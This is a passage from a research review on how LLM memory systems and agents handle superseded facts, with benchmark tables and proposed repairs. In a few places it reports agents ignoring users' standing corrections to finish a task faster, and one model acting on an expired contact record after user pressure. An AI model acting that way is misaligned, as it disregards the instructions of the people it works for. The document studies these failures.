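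Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly without the obsolete statement, but only 33 (44.6%) with it. The larger Qwen3-14B fell from 74 to 65 (87.8%). In all 50 new errors, the models gave the obsolete value. For example, both models named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, as the list required, but switched to Pierre Beaumarchais when the older statement about him was added.

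Here, the model has everything it needs and only has to compare two numbers. By contrast, when the travel example goes from two statements to three, even a perfect reader goes wrong because the statement that cancels the March ban is missing.

The prompt strongly affects the size of the drop. An earlier prompt encouraged the model to answer "UNKNOWN" when unsure. With that prompt, Qwen2.5-7B got 53% right without the obsolete statement and 12% with it, and many of its errors were refusals.

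The same pattern appeared on the 32K list, which has fewer conflicts. Raising the limit from 64 to 512 tokens lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 69% to 58%. Eighteen answers changed from correct to stale, and seven changed from wrong to correct.

The scoring errs in both directions. It rejected "goalie" when the gold answer was "goaltender". It accepted "rugby union", the obsolete value, because the phrase contains the new value, "rugby". Two of Qwen2.5-7B's replies in the substitution experiment contained both values. In one, the model gave Harare as the capital of France, remarked that a false statement had replaced the original, and then added "Paris". The scoring counted this reply as correct. Such cases are too few to explain a drop of 41 answers.

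As in other tests on these lists, world knowledge is a more serious problem. The obsolete value in each of the 50 stale answers is the real-world fact, so the experiment can't separate a preference for older statements from a preference for true ones. World knowledge alone can't explain the errors, since both models accepted every false statement when no other statement conflicted with it. But it may well determine which version the models choose when both are present. The paper suggests separating the two explanations by reversing the order of the statements or using unfamiliar names. Until someone does this, 55 points is probably too high an estimate for private instructions.

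Both models come from the same family, and the researchers used the same 74 questions to develop the prompt. They did not test multi-hop questions or complete memory systems. The problem also seems to shrink with better models, since the drop was much smaller for Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a near-perfect single-hop score on the same list.

### Memories that only partly fit the question

A memory can be correct, up to date and relevant but apply only partly to the question. Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory*, studied memories that hold an earlier question with its answer. For example, a user might ask how to get to a client in their own country, and the assistant might correctly recommend a train. A later question about getting to a client in Oslo resembles that memory, but a train is no longer the right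 recommendation because this client is abroad.

The experiment compared questions to which the stored answer still applied with questions that shared much of the evidence but needed a different conclusion. In the second group, the difference could be outdated, conflicting or irrelevant information, so only some of those questions involve an override. Each cell in the table shows the first group's number on the left and the second group's on the right. The MemGPT system keeps active memories separate from an archive.

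| Memory system, GPT-5.6 Luna answering | Edited facts: applies / differs (%) | Logic: applies / differs (%) | Causal questions: applies / differs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 / 68.9 | 84.9 / 84.7 | 58.8 / 58.4 |
| MemGPT | 82.4 / 65.5 | 91.6 / 82.1 | 79.2 / 48.6 |
| A-Mem | 83.7 / 60.8 | 92.2 / 80.1 | 78.9 / 46.2 |
| Mem0 | 86.1 / 62.2 | 93.4 / 79.4 | 80.4 / 45.5 |
| Graphiti | 88.0 / 57.8 | 94.3 / 77.9 | 82.1 / 43.5 |

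Every memory system raised accuracy when the old answer still applied and lowered it when it didn't. Graphiti had the largest effect in both directions on all three kinds of question, and this also held when Qwen3.8-27B answered. With Mem0 and GPT-5.6 Luna, memory turned 9.7% of the edited-fact questions in the second group from right to wrong, and only 3% from wrong to right. A benchmark in which old answers usually remain valid would therefore favour the systems that do worst after a change.

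Tang and colleagues then measured how much each question overlapped with the retrieved memory. With $Q$ and $M$ as the sets of content words in the two, and the stored answer left out, the overlap is

$$J(Q, M) = \frac{|Q \cap M|}{|Q \cup M|}.$$

The harmful cases were concentrated at moderate levels of word overlap between the memory and the question. Memories that shared few words with the question had little influence on the answer, and those that matched the question almost completely usually came from situations where the old answer still held.

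Another experiment varied the overlap directly by repeating more or less of the memory's evidence in the question. The harm grew as overlap increased, peaked at intermediate levels and then reversed. The initial increase is the more useful finding, because it shows that shared details made a memory more influential before they made it valid. The reversal is less informative because the added overlap gradually restored the details that made the stored answer correct, so at the highest levels the model was right to follow the memory.

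### Knowing that a cancellation exists

In the travel example, an assistant that has only statements 1, 2 and 3 has no sign that anything is missing. It would do better if it knew, before searching, that the store contains a rule the user has cancelled. In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) tested whether a model can judge from a short summary of a store whether it contains such a rule. They call a record "forbidding" when it is no longer active and using it would make the answer wrong.

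The summary shows how many records are active, replaced, cancelled or expired. It also lists the names of stored attributes, such as "hiking_preference", without their values. Its standard form marks which attributes have replaced values but gives only counts for cancelled and expired records.

Mullick and Tüzün asked each of 148 questions about three versions of a store, for a total of 444 cases. One question is what to expect on the user's next trip to Carnival in Brazil. In the first version the trip is still on, in the second the user has cancelled it, and in the third the store never mentioned it. Since the wording is the same each time, a model that sees only the question can't do better than chance. The summaries for the first two versions both contain the name "trip_plan", and the only clue to the cancellation is that the second summary's count of cancelled records is one instead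 of zero.

Each score below is the probability that a reader rates a case with a forbidding record as more suspicious than a case without one, so 0.50 is chance. The name lookup is a simple program that uses embeddings to compare the question with the listed names.

| Reader | Summary names replaced attributes only | Summary names all inactive attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | 0.77 | 0.88 |
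| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.84 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.85 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

When the summary named the affected attribute, no model reliably beat the lookup. The three stronger models led in the middle column because they also used the counts. When Mullick and Tüzün moved the extra count to a different version of the store, these models' answers shifted with it, while the two smaller models showed no reliable change. Naming every inactive attribute helped every reader they tested on both summaries.

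The lists in this test averaged only 2.6 names. When Mullick and Tüzün padded them to 60 names, the lookup's score on replaced attributes fell from 0.92 to 0.74. Scores for Opus 5 and the smaller models also fell, but those for Luna and Sol dropped by only 0.06 to 0.07. A strong model may therefore be worth its cost for a user with years of revised instructions.

These results assume an accurate summary, which requires the memory system to recognize cancellations during ingestion. Mullick and Tüzün also tested summaries made from the records that real systems keep. With metadata from FR-Bank, their own memory system, scores fell from 0.73 to 0.60 for GPT-4.1 mini, from 0.82 to 0.71 for Haiku 4.5 and from 0.75 to 0.59 for the lookup. The stores are synthetic. The study also measures only the judgment, so it is still unknown whether a model that suspects a cancellation would go on to find it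 and answer correctly.

Hiding superseded statements helped *MemTxn* on numbered lists, but it can be risky. FR-Bank's standard settings hide every inactive record during retrieval, and with them it passed only 5% of the questions about cancelled plans. Hiding a superseded fact is fairly safe if its replacement remains visible. A cancelled trip has no replacement, so the model must be given the cancelled record and its label to tell the user that the trip was cancelled.

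## Experiments that try to repair the failures

If changing one stage of a memory system makes stale answers rarer, that stage was probably causing some of them. The repairs published in 2026 differ in where they determine which statement is in force: in a program that runs after retrieval, in the store during ingestion, in the answer prompt, or in the model that keeps the notes, through training. Most of the experiments change several things at once, so even a large improvement may not identify the cause.

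### A program that picks the newest statement

Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, took the choice between an old and a new statement away from the answering model. They posted the paper in June and revised it under a new title in August. Their method answers single-hop FactConsolidation questions in three steps:

1. BM25 retrieves the ten numbered statements that best match the question.
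2. A language model lists the ones about the right subject and relation, with their numbers and values.
3. A line of Python code returns the value with the highest number.

When asked for the capital of India, the model should list statements 158 (New Delhi) and 341 (Grosseto), and the code then picks Grosseto. The model first splits a multi-hop question into smaller ones. The method then answers these in order, putting each answer into the next question.

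| Method | Single-hop, average of four lists (%) | Single-hop, 262K (%) | Multi-hop, average (%) | Multi-hop, 262K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini answers directly | 67.2 | 61 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini lists, code picks | 78.0 | 82 | 30.2 | 27 |
| GPT-4o lists, code picks | 94.8 | 93 | 51.5 | 41 |

The scores are consistent across both versions of the paper, although the first emphasizes the averages and the revision emphasizes the 262K list. The multi-hop score of 41% is better than it looks, because faulty gold answers limit any method that always takes the newest statement to about 66% on that list. On the same list, Pakhomov and Nijkamp's program, which uses no language model, scored between the two versions of this method.

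With GPT-4o-mini, the method beat direct answering by 10.8 points on average and by 21 points on the longest list, although both received the same ten statements. The two set-ups differ in what picks the newest value, but also in the model's task, prompt, output format and temperature (a setting that controls how random its replies are). The first version already attributed the gain to all of these differences together.

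For the revised version, Reddy and Challaram ran the missing control, in which a model, instead of the code, picks from the extracted list. The code's advantage shrank to 2.0 points on average, and it disappeared on the 262K list, where the original gain was largest. On the 205 questions with two or more candidates, the code was right 196 times and the model 184 times.

The program contributes little, so the original title is misleading. Most of the gain seems to come from making the model list the relevant statements before anything chooses among them. Guo and Guo saw something similar when phi-4 listed the relevant events in an access log before answering. The program is still useful in practice because it always treats the same list the same way and a developer can check what it did. The control also doesn't test how well a model picks among many revisions, because these lists rarely contain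 more than two values for an item.

The method didn't help with ordinary conversation. On 45 of LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions, with dates in place of serial numbers, it scored 57.8%, against 64.4% for direct answering, a difference of three questions. Direct answering got five questions right that the method got wrong. Three of these needed a yes or no, but the method returned the supporting fact. A program that always returns the newest value can't answer the other two, because one asked for the previous value and the other needed several values combined.

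Deletion can also do damage when the model groups statements wrongly. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, deleting all but the newest statement in each group the model identified raised GPT-4o-mini's single-hop accuracy on the 6K list from 36% to 80%. On multi-hop questions, the model often merged different relations, so the code deleted facts that nothing had superseded, and accuracy fell from 9% to 4%. When the questions were first split into hops, deletion instead raised accuracy from 14% to 28%. However, the extraction prompt was developed by trial and error on these same questions. On 100 new questions from the 32K list, deletion raised accuracy by only three points, which could be chance.

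### Marking superseded items in the store

StateMem, the method that Fan and colleagues published with StateMemBench, decides during ingestion which statements still hold. It works in three stages:

1. After each turn of the conversation, a language model reads the turn together with every active unit in the store, and writes new units. A unit holds one fact, rule or decision, with its source, a priority (hard or soft) and links to the units it depends on. In the same call, the model can mark older units as superseded and supply replacements.
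2. Ordinary code follows the links. When a unit's status changes, the code flags the units that depend on it as needing a recheck.
3. When a question arrives, the code lists all active units. Flagged units appear next to the change that triggered the flag. Superseded units stay in the store but not on the list. The answering model reads the list along with instructions to recompute anything out of date.

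In the snack pack scenario, where the weekly amount drops from 10 to 7, the model should mark "10 a week" as superseded, the code should flag "20 for the trip", and the answering model should calculate the new trip total of 14.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem answered 36.3% of StateMemBench's questions correctly, compared with 20.5% for embedding retrieval, the best baseline on that model. With Qwen-3.5-9B, it scored 23.3%, about the same as GraphRAG, a graph-based search, which scored 22.4%. Fan and colleagues also tested StateMem with parts removed.

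| Version of StateMem | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) | Qwen-3.5-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Writes units only | 17.4 | 15.5 |
| Also marks superseded units | 29.8 | 17.1 |
| Complete, minus the instructions to recompute | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Complete, minus the flags on dependent units | 37.3 | 22.2 |
| Complete | 36.3 | 23.3 |

On DeepSeek, writing units without marking any as superseded performed worse than plain embedding retrieval. Marking superseded units gave the largest gain on that model, about 12 points, but less than two points on Qwen, apparently because a weaker model benefits little from a cleaner list.

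Flagging dependent units should matter most for questions like the one about snack packs, and Fan and colleagues report that it helps with the kinds of failure it targets. But the overall DeepSeek score rose by a point when they removed it, a difference of only about three questions, so the flags may make no difference overall. In the long scenarios, the flags lowered the score on anti-trap questions by 12.5 points, presumably because they led the answering model to treat decisions that still stood as uncertain. StateMem flags a unit on any link, without checking whether it has other support, as StateGraph does.

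With DeepSeek, StateMem still gave the trap answer to 49% of the questions, compared with 64% for full context. It is also expensive to run because it calls a language model for every turn, which adds up to about 165 calls in a typical short scenario before the first question.

Fan and colleagues caution that StateMem's design mirrors the lazy policies behind the benchmark's traps, so they read its lead as an upper bound. They also tested it on LongMemEval's 500 questions with DeepSeek, where StateMem scored 65.6%, Mem0 59.4% and full context 66.6%. This suggests only that a store that tracks what is current can roughly match full context on ordinary recall while showing the answering model much less text.

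### Putting the procedure in the answer prompt

The same researchers then moved the idea into the answer prompt. Their wrapper leaves the memory system alone and replaces only its final call to the answering model. In that call, the model first writes a trace of at most 250 words. The trace gives the history of each value the question touches, in order and with turn numbers, and the latest inputs to any standing rule. The model then answers under four instructions:

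- A later value supersedes an earlier one.
- A standing rule outranks a single decision.
- The model must recompute derived amounts rather than quote them.
- A fact stops applying only if something explicitly supersedes it or it expires.

In the bonus scenario, the second instruction tells the model to follow the thresholds and ignore the emphatic decision to max out the Roth.

Any prompt that lets a model write notes before answering might help, so Fan and colleagues built a control prompt with the same context, word limit and number of calls. It asks for relevant information but doesn't mention value histories or precedence. They ran six retrieval and memory systems on 60 StateMemBench questions, and the results for five of the systems are below.

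| System | Qwen-3.5-9B: alone / control / wrapper (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: alone / control / wrapper (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 25 / 28 / 57 | 28 / 57 / 72 |
| A-Mem | 23 / 35 / 57 | 33 / 52 / 75 |
| BM25 | 20 / 32 / 57 | 22 / 48 / 70 |
| Embedding retrieval | 22 / 28 / 57 | 32 / 43 / 70 |
| LightMem | 3 / 30 / 62 | 2 / 52 / 68 |

Adding the wrapper raised scores by 32 to 67 points in all six systems. The control accounts for part of that gain, and the structure of the trace and the four instructions account for the remaining 15 to 32 points.

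The larger figure is not a fair measure of how much the wrapper repairs a memory system, because the wrapper also receives the conversation transcript, which the system alone does not. With the transcript available, the choice of memory system makes little difference, which would explain why LightMem ended up level with the others despite returning almost nothing usable.

Access to the transcript can't explain all of the improvement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 14.9% on the full benchmark when it had the whole conversation and answered directly. Even the control's generic notes raised its score to between 43% and 57%. The samples differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of StateMemBench's low scores come from making models answer without writing anything first. This fits poorly with Fan and colleagues' view that a lack of reasoning doesn't cause state drift.

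The wrapper also did much better than StateMem, scoring at least 56.7% on the same scenarios with Qwen, compared with 28.3% for StateMem. Fan and colleagues conclude that deciding at question time is good enough when the transcript fits in the context window, and that a maintained store becomes useful when it doesn't.

Their caution about mirrored traps applies to the wrapper too, because they wrote the four instructions with these failures in mind. On LongMemEval, the structure added 12 to 25 points with Qwen, but its effect with DeepSeek ranged from minus five to plus five. The fourth instruction could lower scores on a benchmark like *STALE*. A user who mentions a broken leg hasn't explicitly superseded anything, so a model that followed the instruction strictly would keep recommending the bike.

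### Training a model to keep its notes current

Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, treated the problem as a skill that a model could learn. In the test, an agent reads one session at a time and keeps notes of at most 300 characters. It rewrites the notes after each session, never sees the old sessions again, and answers the question from the notes alone.

The task is hard even for strong models. Patel used LongMemEval's 78 knowledge-update questions and kept only the sessions that contain the evidence, about two per question.

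| Model | Full context (%) | 300-character notes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82 | 63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 77 |

Patel seems right to attribute the drop to the upkeep of memory rather than to reading comprehension. But the experiment has no comparison with facts that never changed, and notes this short would lose some of those too. When asked where Rachel had moved to, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about her, which is a lost fact rather than an outdated answer.

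On 25 of the questions, GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about two sessions to 48. Raising the memory limit to about 7,150 characters changed all 25 answers but left the score at 28%, because the model gained four correct answers and lost four others. Patel concludes that neither a bigger model nor a bigger memory closes the gap. However, the sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from more space, and the gap was smaller with GPT-5.4 (15 points) than with GPT-4.1 (27 points).

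For training, the environment defines a reward:

$$r = r_{\text{cur}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{stale}}$$

Here $r_{\text{cur}}$ is 1 if the answer contains the current value and 0 if not, $r_{\text{stale}}$ is −1 if the answer asserts a superseded value, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The published training run used only $r_{\text{cur}}$, so a stale answer received the same reward as "I don't know". The run therefore doesn't test whether penalizing stale answers works.

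Patel trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 2,000 synthetic episodes. In one episode, the user settles in Chicago in the first session and mentions a move to Atlanta in the fourth, with small talk in the others. The average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97. Training then stopped by itself, because the method learns from differences between several attempts at the same episode, and nearly every attempt now succeeded. On the 78 real questions, correct answers rose from 7 (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%).

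Six extra answers from a single run could be luck, as Patel more or less concedes. Even if the gain is real, the model may have learned to save more facts rather than to replace old ones, and the two could not be told apart from the reward. Deployed systems have reportedly improved much more. Patel cites an internal OpenAI evaluation in which ChatGPT's memory correctly updated outdated context 75.1% of the time, up from 9.4% in 2024, but OpenAI has not released the test.

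### Retiring a memory that has stopped working

The experiments so far rely on someone stating the change. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that have to detect a change from their own failures. Their simulated agent works through 160 tasks and chooses a tool for each. At some point the accepted tools change without warning, so every lesson in memory about those tasks becomes wrong.

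TEPA files each lesson under a key, such as the type of task, and counts the evidence for it ($s$) and against it ($f$). It estimates the lesson's reliability as

$$q = \frac{s + 1}{s + f + 2}.$$

TEPA retires a lesson if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. It also retires a lesson if its recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three outcomes, so two failures in three are enough. Retired lessons move to an archive that retrieval ignores but developers can inspect. A lesson can return if new evidence supports it.

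| Method | Success after a full reversal (%) |
|---|---|
| TEPA | 95.0 |
| Clearing all memory after a failure | 79.6 |
| No memory | 30.9 |
| TEPA without retirement | 21.1 |
| Last-write rule | 21.0 |
| Append-only memory, which keeps everything active | 21.0 |

After the reversal, an agent with an append-only memory did worse than one with no memory. Zhou and colleagues got almost the same numbers when the tools operated on real files.

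The last-write rule did no better here because this version records only successes. The agent keeps using the old tool, keeps failing, and never produces a success that could overwrite the old lesson. A user who says "use the other tool from now on" would break the cycle. On the 6K FactConsolidation list, where the text states each new value outright, the last-write rule and TEPA both scored 89.0% on single-hop questions, and append-only memory scored 58.3%. TEPA scored 4% on the multi-hop questions, since retiring old facts doesn't help a system find the next fact in the chain.

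No language model took part in the reversal tests. Zhou and colleagues used fixed programs for the agents, so the results show what happens to an agent that trusts its memory completely. They also give a condition for when an append-only memory does more harm than good. Let $\xi$ be the probability that a stale item comes back, $\eta$ the probability that the agent follows it, and $b$ the benefit from memories that still hold. Memory is then worse than none when

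$$\xi\eta > b.$$

$\eta$ varies a lot between language models. In the substitution experiment from *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Qwen2.5-7B followed the obsolete statement far more often than the larger Qwen3-14B. With a better answering model, a stale memory is less likely to be worse than no memory.

In another simulation, users' preferences changed instead of tools. After the reversal, append-only memory scored 13.8%, no memory scored 83.7%, and a version of TEPA that tests lessons before using them scored 87.2%. Careful retirement of lessons undid the harm that memory had caused, but Zhou and colleagues found no reliable difference between that version and no memory over the whole stream.

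### Keeping the value that was replaced

*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026), abbreviated as *MoM* in the discussion of numbered lists, builds a store that determines each item's current value during ingestion without deleting the old one. The store shows the answering model one current value for each item and links that value to the one it replaced. Other operations record an unresolved conflict, resolve it later, or withdraw a value and restore the previous one.

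A language model decides whether two statements concern the same item, and software then uses their order of arrival or their dates to determine which is newer. This division is sensible because software records when each message arrived, while a model can only infer it from the text it receives.

One experiment used statements about household objects that move from place to place. The agent, Qwen3-4B, had to give an object's current location. Four other objects also kept moving.

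| Number of moves | Store with one current value (%) | Ten retrieved statements (%) | The same, with order numbers (%) | That object's statements only, in order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 73 | 98 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 43 | 80 | 99 |
| 8 | 100 | 25 | 64 | 94 |

Retrieval almost always found the right object's statements, but it returned them in order of similarity, so the order did not show which move came last. Adding order numbers helped a great deal. The last column suggests that even a model this small can follow eight moves if it is given them in order and without distractions. The test also suits the store, because every update names its object and the last-write rule always gives the right answer.

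A second experiment is closer to "the freeze is lifted" in the travel example. A statement puts an object in one place, a mistaken update moves it to another, and a later message withdraws the update without repeating the original place. Qin and Lu's store recovered the old value every time if it was still linked, but never if it had been deleted. Searching the raw text worked in 98% of cases when the withdrawal came straight after the mistake, and in 92% when 32 other events came between them.

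Graphiti recovered none of the original places, although all of them were still in its graph. It had closed the old edge when the mistaken update arrived, and it has no operation that reopens an edge. Besides keeping a superseded statement, a store therefore needs to record which statement replaced it and restore the original when the replacement no longer applies.

Storing one value per item also helps with questions that require linking several facts. On FactConsolidation's multi-hop questions, the store scored 41% on the 6K list and 11% on the 262K list with one search per question, while raw statements with order numbers scored 14% and 8%. Letting the model make up to three more lookups raised the store's scores to 53% and 29%. On single-hop questions the two methods were about equal, so the order numbers provide most of the benefit when a question needs only one fact.

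The results were worse on natural conversation. Qin and Lu tested the store on LongMemEval's 78 knowledge-update questions, using full-length histories, and compared it with a plain search over the original messages.

| Method | Correct (%) | Stale answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search over original messages | 69 | 24 |
| The same, dropping the earlier of two conflicting messages | 65 | 9 |
| Store written by Qwen3-4B | 53 | 33 |
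| Store written by a 35B model | 62 | 20 |
| The same, merging similar items more readily | 58 | 13 |

The percentages in the last column cover only the 54 questions for which the judge could identify a stale answer. The smaller model missed updates that users mentioned in passing. In one history, a mortgage amount changed from $350,000 to $400,000 in an aside about looking forward to owning a home, and the model recorded neither figure. The larger model recorded both figures, but it often filed the old and new values of an item under different names, so the new value could not replace the old one.

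The second row of the table shows a compromise. After retrieval, a model checks whether two similar messages give different values for what the question asks about. If they do, the software drops the older one. Stale answers fell by more than half, but a few correct answers were also lost. Applied to all 500 LongMemEval questions, however, the same step lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 45.6%. When a user asks how many films they have watched, the model mistakes each film for an update to the previous one, and the software drops most of them.

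### Deciding at ingestion or when the question comes

Settling overrides during ingestion means later questions take less processing. In the test with moving objects, the answering model read about 30 characters instead of 640, and on Guo and Guo's access logs, the state had saved as much processing as it took to build after about 19 questions. Settling overrides early also keeps superseded statements out of the text the answering model reads. It also lets a system work out consequences that no later search would find, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it wrote the new gym into MEME's text file.

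*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* measures the harm from wrong decisions about which facts are current. It starts with perfect labels and corrupts more and more of them at random. GPT-4o-mini answered 204 synthetic questions under three policies, which gave it every fact without labels, every fact with labels, or only the facts labelled as current or otherwise needed for the question. The first policy scored 62.3%, and the table shows how far above or below that the other two scored.

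| Correct labels (%) | Questions whose key fact the software deletes (%) | Deleting (points) | Labelling only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | +18.1 | +15.7 |
| 89 | 5 | +10.8 | +9.3 |
| 83 | 9 | +7.4 | +5.4 |
| 74 | 17 | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| 61 | 26 | −9.8 | −11.8 |

Deleting facts stopped helping once it removed the key fact for somewhat more than one question in six. Keeping every fact but attaching labels was no safer, because the model followed the labels even when they were wrong. In a separate test with Claude Haiku 4.5, errors that removed a current fact did much more damage than errors that kept a stale one. Filtering gained 4.7 points with a 20% rate of wrongly removed facts, and 18 points with a 20% rate of wrongly kept ones.

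Random errors may also be less harmful than real ones. When fixed rules produced the labels, 81% were correct. Based on the table, we would expect deleting to gain several points at that accuracy, but it gained nothing with GPT-4o-mini. The rules failed mainly because they ignored exact repetitions. If a user says A, then B, then A again, the rules discard the last statement as a duplicate and leave B in force. Passing such cases to GPT-4o-mini raised the gain to only about one point.

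A system that decides early what to keep also can't take the question into account. The previous value is useless for answering "Where do I live now?" but essential for "Where did I live before?" Fan and colleagues tested a version of their wrapper that wrote its 250-word summary before receiving the question. This version did worse than no wrapper and gave the most trap answers of any version.

For a history that fits in the context window, the published results favour keeping every statement and deciding which ones apply when the question is asked, at least with a capable model that has room to write out the chain. Longer histories require some processing before the question is asked, and it is safer to record links between statements than to delete any. The systems built by Zhou and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and Qin and Lu all keep the statements they retire, so a developer can find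 out why an assistant gave a stale answer and reverse a bad decision.

None of these repairs guarantees that an old rule returns when an exception lapses. In the sales report example, Reddy and Challaram's code would pick the August ban in September, because it is the newest statement about the reports. If Qin and Lu's store had accepted the ban as the new value, it would restore the Monday rule only after a message withdrew the ban, and no such message arrives. TEPA would respond only after failures, which in practice means complaints from the user. StateMem could keep both rules active if the model writing the store recognized a suspension, and the wrapper's instructions mention expiry. How often either would apply the right rule in September is unknown, because the published scores don't separate exceptions that lapse from other changes.

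## Tests in which agents act on rules that have changed

An agent that follows an outdated instruction may send a payment or delete files before the user can object, while a user who gets an outdated answer can still read it and reject it. Unlike in question answering, the agent also has to notice that a rule applies without being asked about it. And because it can look things up before acting, a bad decision may come from a failure to check.

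### Choosing which memories to check

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, studied agents that can check only a few of their memories. In the August experiments, an agent chooses growth experiments for an invented software company and inherits six one-line memories. One memory records that discounts won customers but hurt renewals, and warns against using them again. This warning is out of date, because a later analysis traced the drop in renewals to an error and approved discounts. The agent learns of the correction only if it opens the memory's source record. In the travel example, the memory would contain the March ban and the archive would contain "the freeze is lifted".

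On day 76, the agent may open the records behind two memories. On day 79, a competitor cuts its prices again, and the agent must pick one of five actions without further checks. The gold answer is the discount.

Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, opened the discount record in 20% of 900 episodes, compared with the 33% expected from picking two records at random. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning with a neutral remark, the models opened the record in 67% of episodes. Agents seem to see little reason to check a warning that sounds settled.

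In 150 of these episodes, the warning was out of date and the agent chose which two records to open. It rejected the discount in 116 of them (77%), usually because it had not seen the correction. In all 32 episodes where it chose to open the record with the correction, it picked the discount. When the software ensured that one of the two records was the one with the correction, the agent rejected the discount in only 5 of 150 episodes. With ten other models, correct decisions rose from 37% to 99% when the software supplied that record.

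Nakayashiki then added one sentence to the prompt that told the agent to prefer memories containing a limit or prohibition on one of the possible actions. In this version, three of the six memories contained a limit, so the sentence didn't single out the stale one. The table shows how often the agents opened the record that mattered, with 300 episodes per cell.

| Checks allowed | Without the instruction (%) | With the instruction (%) | Random choice among the three limits (%) |
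|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 43.7 | 33 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 99.7 | 67 |

With two checks, the instruction raised correct decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150. This doesn't show that the agents could tell a stale limit from a current one, because in 296 of 300 episodes they opened the same two records, which happened to include the stale one. With a single check, which is a better test, the rates ranged from 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 96% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

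Showing the date of the latest record beside each memory didn't measurably help. Agents that could open two records opened the right one in 19% of episodes without the dates and 15% with them. Three of the six memories had newer records, and agents couldn't tell from a date which change affected the decision. Letting agents open more records did help. In the original set of memories, agents that could open four of the six records found the right one 89% of the time without any instruction.

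The timing makes the agents' choices look worse than they were. On day 76, no agent whose memory included the warning was planning a discount, so the warning was irrelevant to its plan. The discount became attractive only on day 79, after the agent had used up its checks. In many real jobs, an assistant could check again then. Obeying a ban that no longer holds is also often the less serious error. When the memory omitted a warning that was still valid, the models went ahead with the discount in 32 of 150 episodes.

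### Rules the agent has but does not follow

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026, *TellOnce*), who are not the group behind TEPA, studied corrections that users give to coding agents, such as "clean temporary files before finishing". They took 142 cases in which an agent had violated a correction, all from one person's real sessions, and used them to build 19 new tasks with 29 checks on the agent's final reply or files. Six models attempted the tasks, and the prompts left out the preferences under test.

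| What the agent received | Preferences followed (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6 |
| Up to five memories from Mem0 | 42.5 |
| The rules relevant to the task | 54.0 |
| All 29 rules | 55.0 |
| The relevant rules with explicit criteria, checked as the agent worked | 70.1 |

The average agent broke 45% of the preferences even with every rule in its context. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan but didn't follow it in the finished work, while others treated it as less important than completing the task. Mem0's lower score probably comes from both this problem and failures to retrieve the right correction.

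This resembles the state drift that Fan and colleagues describe, but here the agent loses track of a rule over a long task. Where the rule appears may also matter. *Experience Rot* (2026) reports that agents used documentation of a change much more when it was attached to the task message than when it was in the system prompt or a tool's description.

An agent can also give up the current rule under pressure. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KC-Bench*, tested nine models in simulated service jobs, with 74 tasks about conflicts over time. The user asks a personal assistant to use an old contact record, while the contact list and its history show that the record has expired and another is active. The assistant passes if it detects the conflict and avoids acting on the expired record. These are the scores after people checked the results:

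| Model | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 62.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37.8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 33.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23.0 |

In one conversation, the database marked a phone number as "Not in Use". GPT-5.1 first used this information correctly, but a few turns later, when the user insisted on the number, it reversed its conclusion and passed the number to the tool. As with the false premises in *STALE*, the user might have known something newer than the record, but the agent could have asked. Lyu and colleagues don't report how often such reversals happened, and the pass rates don't separate them from cases in which the model never noticed the conflict. Each model had only one attempt per task.

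Agents also repeat old actions after their tools change. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) counts calls to commands that no longer work. Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 of these calls per task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. Persistent memory lowered the count for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.44 but raised it for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2.38 to 2.76.

### Finding the operative rules and applying them

*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates finding the relevant rules from applying them, using 240 tasks based on real rule documents in areas such as tax, procurement and database administration. The facts of each case are spread over several files. In one setting, the agent has to identify the rules that apply and how they are linked, including exceptions and precedence. In another, it receives those rules and has to work out the answer. In the third, it has to do both.

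| Model | Finding the rules | Applying supplied rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.5 | 60.4 | 55.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 61.9 | 56.1 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 59.2 | 56.4 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 52.6 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50.9 | 44.5 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.4 | 35.3 | 27.0 |

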